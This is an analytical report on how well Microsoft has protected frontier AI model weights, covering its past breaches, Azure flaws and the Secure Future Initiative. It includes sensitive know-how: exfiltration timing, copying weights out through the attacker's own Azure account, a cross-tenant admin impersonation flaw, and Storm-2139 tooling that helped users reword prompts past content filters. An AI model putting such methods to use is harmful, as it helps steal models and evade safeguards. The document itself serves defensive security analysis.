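The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the Storm-0558 intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It judged Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and in need of an overhaul. In its view, the company's decisions reflected a culture that put other priorities ahead of security investment and careful risk management.

The Board concluded that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys by hand, finished automating the process or set up an alert for old keys. It found especially troubling Microsoft's decision to stop replacing keys after the outage, which put keeping the service running ahead of protecting it. Companies that run popular AI models face the same choice whenever a security change might interrupt the service.

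The Board was just as critical of Microsoft's detection. Microsoft failed to notice the loss of what the Board called its "cryptographic crown jewels". Its systems accepted tokens it had never issued, and it had no alarm to detect such forgeries. Other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. After the State Department alerted it, Microsoft did not have the records to determine how or when it had lost the key. The Board therefore recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires. An equivalent rule for model weights would require companies to log everyone who accessed the file and keep those logs for longer than most models stay at the frontier.

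The Board also faulted Microsoft for the compromised Affirmed device and the uncorrected blog post. It cited Midnight Blizzard too, though that breach was outside its review because it happened months after the first. The Board wrote that any one of the failings might have been understandable, but together they pointed to a failure of governance. It called on the chief executive and directors to publish a reform plan with a timeline, and to consider holding back new features until security had improved substantially.

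Officials disagree about how much skill the Chinese breach took. At a June 2024 hearing, Mark Green, chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security, called it unsophisticated and avoidable through basic precautions (*A Cascade of Security Failures*, 2025). The FBI and CISA had told the Board that the campaign was consistent with the work of a highly sophisticated state group with particular knowledge of identity systems.

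These views are compatible, because a skilled group can use an easy method when one is available. As far as the public knows, neither breach required anything like OC5, RAND's top class of state operation. The breaches are good evidence that Microsoft was vulnerable to less than a leading state's best effort, and no evidence that it could withstand a stronger attack.

Smith accepted responsibility on Microsoft's behalf for every issue in the report. He told Congress that 16 of the Board's 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft and that the company was acting on all of them. He also said that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, now considered security more important even than the company's work on AI, and that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on security progress. According to The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024), Smith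 also deflected some of the criticism at the hearing.

Rob Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, has since written in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen Microsoft do significant work to remove outdated technology and improve basic security. Much of that work is part of the Secure Future Initiative, which Microsoft began before the Board published its report.

### How stealing weights differs from stealing mail

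Mail services are designed to let people read small messages from anywhere, and Storm-0558's scripts requested mail through an interface that millions of people use every day, so the requests did not stand out much. If the 60,000 State Department emails averaged 100 kilobytes each, they totaled about 6 gigabytes, which would take about 13 hours to copy at 1 megabit a second. A terabyte of model weights would take 93 days at the same speed.

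Customers don't need to download an AI model to use it, so Microsoft can keep the weights in relatively few places, let few people and programs read them, and treat any large outward transfer as suspicious. It can also protect the weights with separate keys and a separate login system, so that a key that opens every mailbox would not also give access to the weights. Microsoft does not appear to have disclosed whether it does this.

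Interrupting a theft also prevents more harm when the target is model weights rather than email. Each stolen email is useful by itself, so the State Department had already lost something when the hackers took the first one. A model with half its layers missing does not work, so Microsoft could still save the model if it detected the theft late, as long as it stopped the copying before it finished.

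Both groups were inside Microsoft long enough to remove much of this advantage. Over six weeks, an intruder could copy a terabyte at about 2.2 megabits a second, which is very little traffic for a data centre. An intruder with administrator rights might be faster. They could try to copy the weights to their own Azure account, which would take only minutes over a fast internal link, and then download them in traffic that looks like a paying customer's.

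Old keys and neglected accounts are as dangerous for weights as for mail, because they can let an attacker in regardless of the size of the files. Stolen mail can also lead to a model. Midnight Blizzard used secrets in executives' messages to reach source code, and a message containing the credentials for a training cluster would be as useful to a thief.

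## Have outsiders reached Microsoft's AI systems or the cloud beneath them?

Outsiders have reached Microsoft's AI work or the cloud it runs on several times, but there is no public evidence that any of them took a frontier model's weights. Microsoft's AI researchers left a storage account open to anyone with the link for almost three years. Criminals used stolen keys to access OpenAI's models on Azure. A security researcher found a way to impersonate administrators at almost any organisation that uses Microsoft's cloud. Journalists discovered that engineers in China were helping to maintain American military systems. More flaws in Azure became public in 2026, and attackers exploited at least two.

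### The 38-terabyte storage link

In July 2020 Microsoft AI researchers published free image-recognition models on GitHub, with a link to download them from Azure storage. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which lets anyone who has the link use the storage without logging in. The creator of such a link can limit it to one file, to reading only and to a few hours, but this one gave access to the whole storage account and allowed visitors to change and delete files. It was due to expire in October 2021. The day after it expired, someone extended it to 2051.

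The account also contained 38 terabytes of private data, according to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* by Wiz, a cloud security company. The data included backups of two employees' computers, which held passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for exposed storage and reported it on 22 June 2023. Microsoft cancelled it two days later. The link had been public for 35 months, and copying everything at 100 megabits a second would have taken about five weeks.

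Neither company's description of the files mentions closed frontier models, but a link like this would have exposed any weights in the same account. Disk encryption would not have protected them, because the storage service decrypts files for anyone with a valid link. An administrator might not have noticed the exposure. Wiz explains that these tokens are created on the user's own computer, so Azure keeps no list of them, and the account still looked private when someone inspected it.

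Visitors could also have replaced the models. The files were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have planted a doctored model and taken over the computers of people who trusted Microsoft's download page. If one of those people worked at an AI lab, the attacker could have used that person's computer to look for more valuable weights.

Microsoft (2023) said that the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. The second claim is hard to assess because Wiz had found passwords and keys in the backups, and Microsoft did not explain why they were harmless. Microsoft's scanning system had detected the link but wrongly marked it as a false alarm, a fault Microsoft has since corrected.

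Microsoft's account does not address whether anyone besides Wiz used the link. Microsoft may have had no way to find out. Wiz notes that customers must turn on detailed logging separately for each storage account, and that Azure's default usage figures go back only 93 days.

### Stolen keys to OpenAI's models

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that a group was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images with the Azure OpenAI Service. An API key is a string of characters that a customer's program sends with each request to show that it is allowed to use the service. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group stole keys from several customers and used them to generate thousands of harmful images with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. It is unclear how long this had been going on before Microsoft noticed.

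Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Some members wrote the software, others supplied it to paying users, and the users made the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. The software sent each request through a server that added a stolen key. It also flagged prompts that Microsoft's filters had rejected, which helped users find wordings that got through.

Microsoft sued in December 2024, and a court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said that members had collected keys that customers had left publicly exposed. But in the complaint, Microsoft says it does not know exactly how the group obtained all the keys.

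None of this gave Storm-2139 the models' weights. Someone with a key can send a prompt to Microsoft's servers and get back text or an image, but the weights stay in the memory of the chips on those servers. The complaint describes three groups of functions, for managing a customer's resources, fine-tuning, and using the models. As Microsoft describes them, none lets a customer download OpenAI's weights.

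Microsoft could therefore still filter and monitor the group's requests, and customers could replace their stolen keys. Those measures would not stop a thief who had copied the weights from using them. Someone with enough stolen access to the service could train an imitation on the model's answers, but it would usually be weaker than the original.

So the case is weak evidence about Microsoft's ability to protect weights. It is better evidence about detection, but it isn't entirely reassuring. Microsoft noticed the thieves when they made images that broke its rules, and a spy who used a stolen key to ask ordinary-looking questions would have been harder to spot.

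Attackers were still trying to steal such keys in 2026. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed installations of LiteLLM, a program that companies use as a single gateway to several AI services. The attackers stole credentials and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. A gateway often stores keys for many models, so one break-in can give access to all of them.

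### The actor token flaw

Stealing weights from storage requires administrator access, or at least permission to read the files. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, the service that handles logins for Azure and Microsoft's office software. The flaw could have given him administrator access to nearly every tenant.

Mollema explains in *One Token to rule them all* that Microsoft's services use "actor tokens" to act for a user when they communicate with one another, for example when the mail service looks something up in an organisation's directory for an employee. A service with an actor token can name the user it is acting for without confirmation from Entra ID.

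An old interface to the directory accepted these tokens without checking that they came from the tenant being accessed. Mollema could therefore get a token in his own test tenant and use it to pose as a user in another tenant, even a global administrator, the role with the widest powers. He also needed the internal number of a user in that tenant, but he estimated that an attacker could guess one in minutes to hours. Storm-0558 had benefited from a similar missing check in Microsoft's mail system two years earlier.

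Customers could not have protected themselves with stricter settings, because actor tokens bypassed organisations' login rules. Each token worked for 24 hours, and nobody could cancel it sooner. Entra ID did not log the issuing of these tokens, and reading a directory through the old interface left no trace in the victim's tenant.

Microsoft fixed the flaw worldwide three days after Mollema reported it on 14 July, and added further restrictions in August. It told him that its internal monitoring found no abuse. The flaw may have existed for years, but its age is not public. Paul Robichaux writes in Practical 365 that in 2018 Microsoft officially retired the service that issued the tokens, although it was still running.

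The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Microsoft argued for a slightly lower score, saying that finding a user's number takes some effort. Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, called it "one of the worst vulns I've ever seen", according to Practical 365.

#### Would it have reached stored weights?

An attacker could probably have used the flaw to reach models that a lab stored in its own Azure tenant. A global administrator can grant themselves rights over everything the organisation rents from Azure, and Mollema concluded that the flaw would have given full access to any resource hosted there. An attacker could have posed as the lab's administrator, given a new account permission to read the storage, and started copying the models.

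An alert lab might have caught the attackers through its audit log, which usually records permission changes, although the entry would have looked like the work of a real administrator. Encrypting the weights with a key that the lab's Entra administrators could not reach could also have stopped the attackers.

It is harder to tell whether the flaw would have exposed the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts or its own MAI models. Mollema pointed out that Microsoft's tenant would have been among the first compromised, because its consultants have guest accounts at many customers, where an attacker could read the consultants' internal numbers. But Microsoft may administer the servers that run these models from a different tenant, or through systems that do not rely on Entra ID.

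A separate tenant would have given little protection by itself, because the flaw let attackers cross from one tenant to another. Separate signing keys would probably have been a good defence. Mollema thought an attack from the ordinary cloud was unlikely to work against national clouds, the isolated versions of Azure for particular governments, because they sign tokens with their own keys, but he could not test this. If he is right, giving the most valuable weights their own login system would protect them much better than giving them their own tenant.

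Mollema came across the flaw while preparing conference talks, 20 months after Microsoft began the Secure Future Initiative. Microsoft said it was already removing the old protocol as part of the initiative and sped up the work after his report.

### Engineers in China on American defence systems

Maintenance work can give people access to a cloud. In July 2025 ProPublica, an American non-profit news organisation, reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft had American "digital escorts" with security clearances supervise the work.

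The escorts often lacked the technical skill to judge what the engineers were doing. Some were former military personnel with little programming experience. RAND's SL3 measures for guarding weights include approval by several people, but a second person adds little protection if they can't tell a repair from an attack, as the escorts often couldn't.

The practice had lasted about ten years. ProPublica did not report that any engineer had misused their access, and there is no public evidence that China's government obtained data this way. The risk is that the government could have asked the engineers for data. In a later article about Chinese attacks on SharePoint servers run by customers, ProPublica cited experts who said that Chinese citizens and companies can hardly refuse a direct request from the security services.

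Microsoft said it had told the US government about the arrangement. But a security plan it submitted to the Defense Department, which ProPublica obtained, did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China. An AI lab that relies on Microsoft's description of who can reach its machines could miss the same kind of information unless it asks specifically about maintenance staff and where they work.

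Within days of the first report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China to support the Pentagon's cloud. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review, and the Pentagon later sent Microsoft a formal warning and demanded an audit. ProPublica reported that in September 2025 the Pentagon banned cloud suppliers from using staff in China on its systems and required them to keep a record of maintenance by foreign engineers.

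These changes protect the Defense Department but do not cover the commercial cloud on which AI labs rent computers. Microsoft has not made clear which countries' engineers maintain the machines that hold frontier weights. It had also used escorts in its Government Community Cloud, which serves other public bodies. ProPublica reported that Microsoft would not say whether engineers outside the United States would take over the defence work, or whether it would keep using escorts.

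### New flaws in 2026

The 2026 flaw closest to the models was in Microsoft Foundry, and its severity score was again 10.0. One of Foundry's critical functions did not check who was using it, so an outsider could gain higher privileges over the network. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (2026) reported in September that a researcher, Rémy Marot, had found the flaw, that Microsoft had fixed it, and that there was no evidence of attacks. The flaw might have exposed weights if the higher privileges included control over the servers that run the models, but not if they covered only a customer's settings and data.

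Wiz found a flaw with a wider reach in Cosmos DB, a database service that many Azure customers use. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* describes a single secret that would have let an attacker read and change every database in the service, including Microsoft's own. Companies normally store large weights as files elsewhere, but Expert Insights' *Cosmos DB Flaw Put Every Database On The Service At Risk* reports that Entra ID keeps data in Cosmos DB. Wiz raised the possibility that an attacker could have moved from there to other services.

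Wiz reported the flaw in November 2025. Microsoft issued a first fix within two days but took until July 2026 to remove the underlying weakness in every region. It reviewed its access logs and found no unauthorised activity apart from the researchers' tests. This is better evidence than Microsoft could offer for the actor token flaw, because here there were logs to review.

Wiz has an interest in publicising Microsoft's failures because it now belongs to Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google competes with Azure. But Microsoft accepted the finding, and outside researchers agreed that it was serious. One of them, Karl Fosaaen of the security company NetSPI, also cautioned in Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026) that researchers find such flaws from time to time across cloud services.

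AI tools have created new ways into Microsoft's systems. Azure SRE Agent is an AI system that troubleshoots customers' cloud operations. Until Microsoft fixed a fault in the agent's login checks, a user from any tenant could listen in as it handled another customer's commands and credentials, according to Spcnet.it's *CVE-2026-32173* (2026). Researchers at Enclave AI found the fault and published it in April. Knight's *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (2026) reports that another research team showed in August that a Word document could break out of the closed environment where Microsoft's Copilot assistant runs code and reach into Azure.

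#### The flaws that attackers used

Researchers found most of these problems before there was any sign of an attack. Two other flaws are more worrying because attackers exploited them. The first, in Entra ID, could let an attacker run their own code on the service. Microsoft confirmed that someone had exploited it and said it had fully dealt with the problem, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Severe Entra ID Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Allowing Remote Code Execution* (2026). Entra ID controls who can administer what on Azure, so a lab storing weights there would need to know what the attackers reached.

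The second flaw was in Azure API Management, a gateway that passes requests to a company's other systems and often stores the credentials for them. Microsoft identified the flaw on 18 November 2026 and fixed it the next day, but attackers had already stolen credentials. *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the victims included the Norwegian energy companies Equinor and Skagerak Energi. Microsoft said the flaw affected customers who had not followed its security advice. The fix did not cancel the stolen credentials, so customers had to replace them.

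*Fortune 500 Companies Hit in Azure Data Theft Campaign* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a hacker also claimed in August to have taken millions of records from the Azure tenants of large companies, including McDonald's and Vodafone. Such a theft doesn't require a flaw in Azure, since a customer's stolen password can be enough.

None of these reports links an attack to the weights of MAI models or any other frontier model. The number of flaws is a poor measure of Azure's security. Microsoft fixed a record 974 flaws across its products in its September update, which could reflect more thorough searching, worse software or both. A more informative sign is that the actor token, Foundry and SRE Agent flaws in Azure all came from missing or incomplete checks on who was making a request. Such flaws can let an attacker get past the separation between tenants without stealing a password.

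### Would the public know about a theft?

A theft of weights becomes public only if the victim notices and discloses it or the thief reveals it. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models became known because copies circulated online. Fireworks itself told customers that intruders had taken incomplete models in October 2026. A state that stole a model could run it in secret, and would have good reason to, since publicity would help the victim find the security flaw and give rivals the model too.

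The lack of a known theft from Microsoft is therefore stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states. Suppose someone thought, before checking the news, that there was a 20% chance that a criminal group had stolen a frontier model from Microsoft, and a 90% chance that such a theft would have become public. Finding no report should lower their estimate to about 2%. If they started with the same 20% for a state but thought its theft had only a 30% chance of becoming public, their estimate should fall only to about 15%. These numbers are invented, but under most reasonable assumptions the estimate would fall further for criminals than for states.

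The quality of Microsoft's records matters for the same reason. Robichaux asked how Microsoft could know that nobody had abused actor tokens when it did not log their use. Weights are easier to monitor than a directory because they are so large, and Microsoft may keep detailed logs of everyone who reads them. If it does, the lack of a reported theft is fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen weights through the systems those logs cover. Microsoft does not appear to have published what it logs for frontier weights or how long it keeps the logs.

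## Does the Secure Future Initiative cover model weights?

The Secure Future Initiative (SFI), Microsoft's company-wide security reform, protects model weights indirectly. It strengthens the security of the logins, keys, networks and software that a thief would have to get past to reach a model. But none of its published objectives is about protecting AI models, and Microsoft does not report how much of the work it has done on the machines that hold model weights.

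Microsoft launched the initiative on 2 November 2023, citing a rise in attacks on identity systems (Microsoft, 2023). Midnight Blizzard began guessing passwords later that month. In May 2024, after the Cyber Safety Review Board's report, Microsoft expanded the initiative, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, made security the company's top priority. Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) set some absolute goals, such as bringing 100% of the company's tenants up to its best-practice standards, including those acquired with other companies or created by employees.

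The Secure Future Initiative has 28 objectives and six pillars, which cover identities and secrets, tenants, networks, engineering systems (which build and release software), threat detection, and response. By April 2025 Microsoft had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. It published progress reports in September 2024, April 2025, November 2025 and July 2026.

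### Repairs since the two breaches

The initiative has closed several of the gaps that helped Storm-0558. Microsoft now keeps the keys that sign login tokens in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that use a key without releasing it. It also replaces them automatically instead of by hand. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) lists this work as complete for the public cloud and the US government clouds. By November 2025, Microsoft had also moved about 95% of the machines that sign Entra ID tokens to confidential computing.

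Microsoft has restricted access to crash dumps from its production systems. This could protect weights directly, since a dump from a machine running a model might contain part of the model. Microsoft has also set up alerts that page staff when anyone interacts with the systems that hold signing keys. It keeps the security logs of its identity systems for two years and gives all Microsoft 365 customers audit logs that once required a premium licence.

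Other changes address the kind of neglect that let Midnight Blizzard in. By April 2025 Microsoft had removed 6.3 million tenants, and by July 2026 it had shut down 1.4 million unused applications. Employees' new test tenants now have secure settings and a limited lifetime. By November 2025 Microsoft required a locked-down device for access to production systems, which makes it harder for attackers to exploit an engineer's compromised device, as Storm-0558 did.

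These changes matter for any model that an attacker could reach with a forged token or through a forgotten application. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, OpenAI's research supercomputers are built on Azure and use Entra ID for logins. If OpenAI still uses that design, better protection for Entra ID's signing keys also makes it harder to forge a login to the clusters where OpenAI trains its models.

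A hardware security module can't protect model weights the way it protects a signing key, which is small enough to stay inside the device permanently. Running a model requires loading perhaps a terabyte of weights into the memory of AI chips, so the weights have to leave any secure storage Microsoft keeps them in.

### What the reports say about AI

The 25-page September 2024 report does not mention model weights, training clusters, MAI models or the models that Microsoft hosts for other companies. Microsoft's web summaries of the three later reports do not mention them either, though this is weaker evidence because summaries leave things out, and the April 2025 report alone has 28 pages. But Microsoft's documentation page *Secure Future Initiative what's new* describes each objective as it stood in November 2025, and none concerns the theft of a model.

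The reports discuss AI mostly as a tool for defenders. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), the blog post that accompanied the July 2026 report, describes a group of AI agents that examine a cloud service's code, login settings, network and running state together to find weaknesses that are dangerous only in combination. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of the agents' findings. In November, *Security for the agentic era, powered by Microsoft Perception* (Holeček, 2026) announced updates to Microsoft's AI security products for customers.

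An AI agent that finds flaws in Azure helps protect model weights only if Microsoft runs it on the services that store or load them, and Microsoft has not said publicly whether it does. Attackers can also use AI to look for the same flaws.

The reports contain less about securing AI. In April 2025 Microsoft said that its AI development now included security and safety reviews led by its Artificial Generative Intelligence Safety and Security Organization. Microsoft did not specify in its summary whether these reviews check who can read a model's weights or concentrate on harmful answers from the finished product.

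Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) describes the Azure Integrated HSM as protection for "cloud and AI workloads". The HSM is a Microsoft-designed security chip in Azure's infrastructure that keeps encryption keys inside its hardware. Microsoft or a lab could use it to protect the key to a model's stored weights, but it would do little to stop an intruder who had taken over a server permitted to use that key.

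Microsoft comes closest to naming the theft of model weights in a policy paper, *Shaping Global Policy for a Secure Future*, which presents the initiative to governments. Its aims include "the security of AI systems, models, and serving infrastructure", which plainly covers model weights. However, the section on this aim begins with AI for cyber defence, then lists ordinary measures such as multifactor authentication and role-based access. The only two AI-specific threats it names are data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in the material a model reads), which make a model misbehave but don't involve stealing it.

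Microsoft's *From capability to responsibility* (May 2026) goes further in describing the danger, calling AI systems "high‑value targets" that need stronger protection for models, data and the infrastructure beneath them. But the post's example of what SFI has done is using AI to find and fix flaws faster.

Microsoft has also added SFI guidance on securing AI agents, modelling threats to AI systems and responding to AI incidents. The guidance advises customers on the AI they build or use, so it does not show how Microsoft guards the models in its own data centres.

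### The six pillars and the steps of a theft

Each pillar would obstruct a different step in stealing weights. The figures below are the latest on Microsoft's website, some from July 2026 and some from November 2025.

| Pillar | What it would obstruct | Latest figures | What they leave unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities and secrets | Logging in with a stolen password, or forging a login token | 99.97% of user and device pairs have phishing-resistant login (July 2026) | Which accounts make up the rest, and whether any can reach weights |
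| Tenants and systems | Moving from a test tenant or minor account to a system that holds weights | 98.7% cross-boundary credential isolation (July 2026); programme to reduce high privileges 78% complete (November 2025) | What the other 1.3% of credentials open, and whether AI clusters have a boundary of their own |
| Networks | Reaching stored weights from the internet, or sending them out | More than 732,000 resources closed to public access (July 2026) | How many remain open, and whether machines with weights have an output limit |
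| Engineering systems | Planting malicious code in the software that trains or serves a model | 83% of software pipelines cannot fetch packages from unapproved sources (July 2026) | Whether the pipelines for AI software are in the other 17% |
| Detection | Copying weights unnoticed | More than 350 detection rules (July 2026); 72% of services use the standard log format (November 2025) | Whether any rule looks for the copying of a model, and whether AI services keep standard logs |
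| Response | Exploiting a flaw before Microsoft fixes it | 72% success in fixing cloud flaws within a shortened deadline (November 2025) | How quickly Microsoft could stop a copy in progress |

Phishing-resistant login uses a method, such as a passkey, that a fake login page cannot capture. Cross-boundary credential isolation means a password or key from one tenant or environment does not work in another. That isolation would have hindered Midnight Blizzard's move from a test tenant to the corporate mail system.

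Some of the totals are hard to interpret without knowing what Microsoft counts. The company gives a figure of 732,000 resources but does not say how many are still open to the public, the number that would matter to someone looking for another link like the one Wiz found. Microsoft's documentation also uses 99.97% for phishing-resistant login on Android devices alone in November 2025, when the figure for all users and devices was 99.6%.

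The network pillar matters especially for files as large as model weights. Microsoft said in 2024 that its services would no longer have open outbound connections by default, and that it would tag its network addresses to identify the owner of any traffic. That would help staff notice a training cluster sending data to an unexpected destination. By November 2025 it had tagged 21% of its own addresses. The draft SL5 standard specifies a cap on the amount of data a machine can send, which neither measure provides.

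The published objectives also omit some of the ways to steal weights that RAND describes. They don't address physical access to the chips in a data centre or specifically address bribed or planted employees, though several would limit what such employees could do. For example, Microsoft has reduced permanent administrator access to its engineering systems and requires a minimum number of approvers for code changes. But an engineer who needs to read a model's weights for work would still have authorised access to them.

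### Why the last 1.3% matters

Microsoft's figures have improved quickly. The share of user and device pairs without phishing-resistant login fell by more than 90% between November 2025 and July 2026, from 0.4% to 0.03%. Credential isolation rose from about 94% in April 2025 to 98.7%, closing nearly four-fifths of the gap to 100%.

But a state attacker needs only one usable path. A 0.03% gap leaves 30 of every 100,000 user and device pairs without strong login, and Midnight Blizzard got in through one such account.

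Microsoft does not appear to publish the total number of credentials from which the 98.7% is calculated. If the total were 110,000, roughly the number of certificate registrations it had isolated by September 2024, the remaining 1.3% would be 1,430 credentials. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of giving a patient intruder a path to weights, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.999^1,430, or about 76%. At the April 2025 level, 6,600 credentials would have remained, and the chance would have been more than 99%. To bring the chance below 10%, Microsoft would have to isolate about 99.9% of all 110,000.

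The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. The figure could be much too high, because Microsoft says it orders the work by risk. If it isolated the credentials near valuable systems first, the remaining ones might not give access to anything important. The figure could also be too low, because the last systems to meet a new standard are often old ones that staff are afraid to change, and attackers look for those.

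A second layer of defence would greatly reduce the risk. If network controls independently stopped nine out of ten intruders who had found a usable credential, each credential would have a one in 10,000 chance of leading to weights, and the overall chance would fall from 76% to about 13%. Microsoft made a similar case for the whole initiative in its July 2026 post, arguing that the most serious failures come from gaps that attackers can chain together, and that the initiative's controls reinforce one another.

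How well the controls on the network, the storage and the key service protect model weights depends on how independent they are. If all three trust the same login system, someone who can forge a login may get past all of them. The actor token flaw was such a case. Three months before Dirk-jan Mollema found it, Microsoft had reported that one hardened piece of software checked 90% of Entra ID tokens for its own applications. The old directory interface that had the flaw may have been in the remaining 10%, or Microsoft may not have counted actor tokens.

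A high percentage is therefore good evidence that Microsoft has made opportunistic attacks harder, but weaker evidence of protection against a state that can spend months looking for the remaining exceptions. Microsoft's figures also do not show how many of RAND's recommended independent layers protect any particular model.

### How much of the work is finished?

In July 2026 Microsoft reported that three objectives had reached their target, three were nearing completion and twelve had made significant progress. If there are still 28 objectives, the web summary does not describe the other ten. It also does not identify the three that reached their target.

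The objectives have moved towards completion more slowly than a reader would expect from their individual percentages. In April 2025, five were nearing completion and 11 had made significant progress. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists five and 12 in those categories. So over 15 months, the number of objectives in the top three categories rose from 16 to 18, although three of them are now complete.

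According to the November 2025 descriptions of each objective, Microsoft had tagged only about a fifth of its network addresses, and more than a quarter of its services did not fully meet its logging standard. Its programme to remove unnecessary permissions from applications was 78% complete. An unmonitored application with permission to read a model's storage would be an attractive target for anyone trying to steal the weights.

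Preparation for quantum computers was also at an early stage, with some pilot projects in progress. Microsoft now aims to move its critical products to quantum-resistant encryption by 2029. The move is less urgent for stored or transmitted weights than for diplomatic mail, because a spy who records an encrypted model today and can't decrypt it until the 2030s will have an obsolete model.

Microsoft acknowledged in September 2024 that some objectives may never reach 100% because the amount of work keeps changing. New tenants, machines and acquisitions keep arriving, and AI clusters are among the fastest-growing parts of its business. A percentage could therefore fall because the company is growing, or stay the same even though a lot of new work has been done.

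Outsiders have had difficulty judging the results. TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism*, which covered the first report, noted that Microsoft had not specified which login methods it counted as phishing-resistant. Paul Robichaux, who works for a data protection company, wrote in Practical 365's *Practical Protection* that outsiders could not easily tell whether SFI was working. He thought Microsoft had clearly invested a great deal, and praised a new feature that links every action in Entra ID to the login it came from. If weights were stolen, that feature could help investigators trace what the intruder had opened.

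Microsoft chooses, collects and publishes the figures itself. They are probably accurate, since false ones would be a serious liability after the Board's criticism of its uncorrected blog post. But they measure how widely Microsoft has installed its controls, not whether a skilled attacker could get past them. Microsoft says its own attack team tested the new protections for signing keys and that it added further defences as a result. It has not published a comparable test in which the team tried to steal a model.

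### The 2026 pact to protect OpenAI

Microsoft made a more direct commitment to OpenAI in April 2026. OpenAI agreed to give Microsoft access to its most capable models for security work through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In return, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models*, Microsoft would commit its entire cybersecurity team to protecting OpenAI's models, infrastructure and shared customers. Windows Report's *Microsoft and OpenAI Expand Partnership to Boost AI Cybersecurity* reports only that Microsoft's security teams would help.

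Under the Trusted Access pact, OpenAI provides AI for defence and Microsoft helps to secure AI. The companies cited the Secure Future Initiative when they announced the pact. Hacklido's *Microsoft and OpenAI tighten Trusted Access pact to defend AI infrastructure*, a less established source, reports that Microsoft is applying the initiative and its Defender security software to protect OpenAI.

This is the clearest public link between Microsoft's security work and another company's frontier models. It could benefit both companies. Microsoft sees attacks on many customers and may recognise a state hacking group that OpenAI has never encountered, and OpenAI's models could find flaws in the cloud that OpenAI depends on.

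The reported terms are too general to show how well they protect weights. Protecting "models" could mean preventing theft of the weights or stopping criminals such as Storm-2139 from using stolen API keys. The reports give no security level and no deadline for telling OpenAI about an intrusion. It is also unclear whether Microsoft would help guard OpenAI's models on Amazon's cloud, where Microsoft's staff and tools would not normally operate.

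Closer cooperation could also increase the risk of theft if Microsoft's security staff need access to OpenAI's systems to defend them, because an attacker would have more people and accounts to target to reach the weights. Monitoring that lets staff see suspicious activity without being able to read the model would avoid much of this risk, but the companies do not appear to have published how they arranged monitoring.

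Anthropic has no equivalent public agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft takes part in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to a powerful model so they can secure software. The project is another use of AI for defence, and it does not commit Microsoft to protecting Claude's weights.

### Who answers for AI security inside Microsoft?

Microsoft has had a deputy chief information security officer (CISO) for AI since at least September 2024. That month's report listed AI as one of 13 areas with a deputy CISO, but did not name the AI deputy or describe the job in detail. Each deputy is accountable for the security of one area, either an engineering division or a company-wide function such as identity.

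The chief information security officer (CISO) and the deputaries sit on a Cybersecurity Governance Council, which is responsible for the company's overall cyber risk. The CISO, who was Igor Tsyganskiy in 2024, passes the council's reports to senior leaders and the board. In 2024, senior leaders reviewed SFI every week, and the board received updates every quarter. Every employee's performance review now includes security.

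This is a marked improvement on the arrangements the Review Board criticised, because a named office is now accountable for AI. But a theft of weights could involve several deputies. If an intruder forged a login, used it to administer Azure and copied a model from a training cluster, the deputies for identity, Azure and AI would all have some responsibility. The deputy for supply chains and third parties, a post Microsoft added in November 2025, might also be involved if the cluster was in a rented data centre.

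Shared responsibility works well if someone has the authority to settle conflicts between these areas. The AI division might want to give hundreds of researchers quick access to a new model, while the security staff might want to limit access to a few dozen. Microsoft has not said publicly who makes that decision for MAI models, or whether the deputy CISO for AI can stop a training run or a release because the weights are poorly protected.

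### Coverage by name and by implication

In Microsoft's public material on SFI, the policy paper names AI models as something to protect, and the pact with OpenAI does the same for OpenAI's models. Neither sets a measurable target for weights. Any other protection the initiative gives weights is implied, and its extent depends on who runs the model.

The Secure Future Initiative (SFI) should protect Microsoft's MAI models the most. Microsoft trains them on its own Azure cluster with its own employees, so SFI's rules on logins, devices, tenants and logs ought to apply throughout. The same is broadly true of the OpenAI models that Microsoft serves from its own servers. For models that OpenAI and Anthropic run themselves on Azure, SFI improves the security of the underlying cloud but does not govern the labs' employees, passwords or applications. A similar gap exists for an MAI model adapted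 for a customer if the customer's administrators can access the weights file.

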